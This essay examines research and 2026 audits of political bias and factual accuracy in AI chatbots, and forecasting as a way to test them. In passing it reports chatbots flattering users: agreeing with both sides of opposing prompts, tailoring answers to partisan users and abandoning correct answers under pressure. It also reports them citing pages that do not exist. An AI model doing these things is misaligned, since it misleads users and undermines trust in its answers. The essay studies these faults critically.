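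Even an answer key of uncontroversial facts may have political side effects. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, and simple true and false statements written by AI. On each dataset, they trained base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

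In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with the size of the model.

Many of the statements express values rather than factual claims. One pair, for example, contrasts support for a woman's right to choose an abortion with the view that abortion should be illegal. The result therefore doesn't show that the reward models made factual errors, or that the left is right about the facts more often. The 12 results are also less independent than they seem, because all the models came from one family, Pythia, and all the political statements came from GPT-3.5.

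Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. One was that the datasets contained political material. They found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, but the lean remained after they removed it and trained on the rest. The other was that words like "not" were common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, so a reward model could have learned to give both lower scores. They trained a very simple model that used only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the AI-written facts, but its results showed no clear relation to the lean on the other three datasets. Crude word patterns are therefore an unlikely cause in most cases. A subtler similarity of tone is still possible, such as left-leaning statements sounding more like a textbook.

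Pretraining is another possible cause. Web text may link scientific writing with left-leaning positions, so that rewarding one makes a model produce more of the other. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes the left lean of chat models to their training data. But earlier research cited by Fulay and colleagues found that base models were further to the right before fine-tuning than after it, so pretraining can't fully explain the lean.

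Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that honesty itself makes models lean left, because an honest model has to side with the evidence on matters such as climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. He cites the reward-model result in support. His argument could explain a lean on those subjects, but not why the models trained on truthfulness data leaned furthest left on labour unions, where there is no comparable scientific consensus, or why they preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. The argument also depends on which facts are considered, because each party has its own popular falsehoods.

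The experiment can't separate these causes. Fulay and colleagues concede that their reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. A useful control would train the same models on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that they learn to prefer the false statements. If the models still leaned left, something other than the true and false labels would be causing the lean. If they leaned right instead, the cause would be truth or something that accompanies truth in those datasets.

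Later work has found more evidence of the pattern but has not identified its cause. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models with German political parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches voters to parties, and also found the strongest left lean in the larger models. The shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found suggest that some of a chat model's lean comes from adapting its answers to the person it assumes is asking. That can't easily explain the 2024 result, because those reward models were not trained to please users.

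To find out whether leaning toward one side has made a model less accurate, a developer has to ask it factual questions that each side's supporters tend to get wrong.

### Three audits from 2026

Just Facts, an American policy research institute, tried to do that. Its president, James Agresti, describes the results in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026). Two other audits took different approaches. Forum AI, a startup founded in 2025, presents its work in *Introducing NewsBench*, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, presents its own in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

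| | Just Facts | Forum AI | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, multiple choice | 3,136 prompts on news and public affairs | 22, asked every day for ten weeks |
| Source of the standard | Just Facts' own key | Criteria from a bipartisan group of experts | Full Fact's own model answers |
| Grader | Comparison with the key | AI judges | Fact-checkers |
| Main result | 74 of 400 answers wrong | About 30% of answers contained an error | Mostly accurate, with outdated and over-general answers |

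Just Facts took some sensible precautions. It fixed its plan of analysis in advance, used new accounts so that the chatbots couldn't adapt to a known user, and published every question and answer. It reports its scores as percentages for each side. Those percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers fit a test with 33 questions aimed at falsehoods from the right and 67 aimed at falsehoods from the left, which gives these counts:

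| Chatbot | Wrong on the 33 aimed at the right's falsehoods | Wrong on the 67 aimed at the left's falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2 (6%) | 17 (25%) |
| Gemini | 3 (9%) | 16 (24%) |
| Claude | 3 (9%) | 13 (19%) |
| Grok | 9 (27%) | 11 (16%) |

Agresti notes that only ChatGPT's gap is statistically significant. That gap would no longer be significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons. Three of the four chatbots show gaps in the same direction, but they answered the same questions, so a few hard or badly keyed items on one side would shift all their gaps together.

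Some items do look badly keyed. Rzeczpospolita, a Polish newspaper, describes one where all four chatbots said that the US violent crime rate in 2023 was near its lowest in 50 years. Just Facts marked this as a falsehood from the left because Justice Department data show a 37% rise between 2020 and 2023. Both statements can be true, since the rate in the department's survey of crime victims fell from about 80 per 1,000 people in 1993 to 16 in 2020, then rose to 22 in 2023. Whether 22 is near the lowest depends on what "near" means. This item accounts for four of the 57 errors in the right-hand column.

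On another item, ChatGPT and Gemini said that JD Vance, the vice-president, had called school shootings a "fact of life". According to the answer key, he was referring to the existence of "psychos" who want to make headlines. The dispute is over what he meant, so a transcript of his words may not settle it.

Wording also mattered in a follow-up exchange, when Claude was asked whether the total death rate in the main trials of two COVID-19 vaccines was higher in the vaccine group or the placebo group. Claude answered "vaccine", and Just Facts lists the correct answer as "about the same". Claude was right about which number was larger, since the rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group. But so few people died in either group that the difference could easily be chance, so Just Facts is right about what the trials show. Reviewers with opposing views would probably have caught all three problems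 before anyone put the questions to a chatbot.

When Just Facts later challenged a comment that Claude had added to this answer, Claude conceded, and Agresti treats this as an admission of error. The concession is weak evidence about who was right, because chatbots often abandon correct answers under pressure.

The scores may also be too high. Many of the questions came from Just Facts' own online quiz, and Grok and Claude cited its website in some of their answers, so a chatbot could have found the answer key. The finding about sources is more reliable, because anyone can check whether a page exists, whatever their politics. Only 46% of the 419 sources that the chatbots supplied existed and supported the answer, and 104 of the pages didn't exist.

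Forum AI ran a much larger test with a more alarming result: it rated 90% of answers about the US midterm elections as flawed. An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned towards one party or relied on a poor source. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* puts the share of election answers with a factual error at nearly 36%, so more than half of all the answers were flawed only because of partisan lean or poor sourcing.

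The factual error rates were about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. An answer failed if it contained at least one error, which penalises long answers. If 2% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and errors are independent, 18% of its answers will fail when each makes ten claims, and 40% when each makes 25. Some of the difference between chatbots may therefore come from the length of their answers. The mix of questions also affects the error rate. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that the rate was 26% on lasting topics and 44% on breaking news. A test with equal numbers of each would have given an overall rate of 35%.

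Forum AI's judges are AI models that it adjusted until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. If they wrongly failed 14% of accurate answers, they could not have failed only 9% of ChatGPT's answers, so their false alarm rate must be below 14%, at least for ChatGPT. It is harder to know whether the judges are equally fair to all four chatbots. The choice of experts matters even more, and Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* calls it arguably the most consequential choice in an evaluation. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes refining the criteria whenever experts disagree, until they give consistent verdicts. This makes the grading more reliable, but the resulting answer key follows expert consensus and can turn a real dispute into an agreed rule.

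A related problem is that the neutrality test doesn't check whether a claim is true. Asked why fewer women than men enter technology jobs, Grok attributed most of the gap to differences in interests and "cognitive profiles". Forum AI lists this as a breach of neutrality, but it is a claim about causes that could be right, wrong or partly right. A pair of prompts on voter ID laws worked better, one stating that the laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both prompts, Grok sided with the political right both times, and Claude and Gemini discussed both views without endorsing either.

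Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth. The other three developers did not comment, according to The Straits Times. Agresti's article includes no reply from any of the four. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, argues that without outside tests the developers are judging their own work. That is true, but Forum AI wants its experts' judgement to shape how AI systems learn, so it has an interest in finding that those systems need it.

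Full Fact asked far fewer questions than the others, but it repeated each one daily and found something they missed, which is that a chatbot could be wrong one day and right the next. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions, on subjects such as support for asylum seekers. Their most common faults were giving old figures as current and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. Twenty-two questions are too few to support a precise error rate.

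The choice of subject made a large difference to the results, even within one organisation. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims then circulating online, and this time several repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives roughly three-quarters of the time. It also quotes researchers who think chatbots should be compared with the search engines people would otherwise use, which none of the three audits did.

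The audits rank the chatbots very differently. Claude got the most questions right in Just Facts' test, with 84 of 100, but in Forum AI's test its error rate was more than four times ChatGPT's. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a model or a training method. The findings on political lean are more credible, because two organisations with different answer keys both found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leaned left and Grok leaned right.

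### Letting events supply the key

Forecasting avoids most disputes over the answer key. A model assigns a probability to a claim, and later events show whether the claim was true. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a continuous test of this kind, called FutureEval, in February. Because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecasts, the model cannot have seen them in training, and raters' beliefs cannot affect them.

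AI forecasters improved rapidly during the year. In February, Metaculus still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the platform's spring Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI, and an AI came third. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

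A single Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the order. But other evidence also puts AI level with the best people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches that conclusion on a separate test, though it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction.)

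Detecting a small difference in Brier score takes many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an earlier comparison in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster 0.111. If the difference between two forecasters' scores typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next, it would take more than 4,000 questions to show that a gap of 0.003 was not due to chance. The comparison also used events that had already happened, so the system may have found some of the answers in its web searches.

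A more serious worry for a developer who wants a model to follow evidence is that a forecaster can do well by copying other people. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where the price summarises what traders believe. *The copier line* explains that ForecastBench measures the difficulty of each market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Its scores on those questions therefore compare a forecaster with the price, and a model could match that standard by repeating the price. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to markets will move whenever they do, even if they are overreacting to news. A model that copies prices is following a consensus, although a well-informed one. To test whether the model can weigh evidence for itself, the developer should hide the prices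 or use questions that have no market.

A system that forecasts well may also be inaccurate on the disputes that divide raters. The systems that win forecasting tournaments can spend a long time on research and have no user to please. A chatbot might forecast unemployment well and still tell partisan users what they want to hear about last year's figures. The developer can test for this by having users from each side ask the forecasting questions.

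Disputes about history have no future outcome against which to check a model's answer, and the deciding evidence may be lost. Skill at forecasting elections, such as knowing how often polls miss, helps little in judging what officials knew about a danger 40 years ago. Before an archive opens or a court releases documents, a tester can ask the model what they will contain. Such cases are rare, and relying on them skews the test toward disputes for which records survive.

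Even a complete record of events isn't enough to check claims about causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* starts with conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. Researchers expected gradual improvement but had not yet measured how good current systems were.

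An accurate conditional forecast can still be a poor guide to causes. If voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already weakening, a crash is more likely in years when the opposition wins, even if its victory does nothing to cause one. The developer can avoid this problem by asking a model to predict the result of a randomised trial that researchers have registered but not yet reported, such as a new trial of sugar and behaviour. Because chance decides who gets the sugar, the trial tests whether sugar itself affects behaviour. This method does not work for policies such as a national tax reform, which nobody can randomise.

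Some disputes are about definitions. The writer of a forecasting question has to settle these before the model answers, by specifying what counts as a yes and which source will be used to check the answer. The answer to the Just Facts item on crime depended on the meaning of "near", and a question about whether crime will be near its lowest level next year would have the same flaw. A tester can fix this by replacing "near" with a number and naming the survey. If people prefer different measures, such as surveys of victims and police records, the tester can ask about each one separately and check that the model gives the right figure for both.
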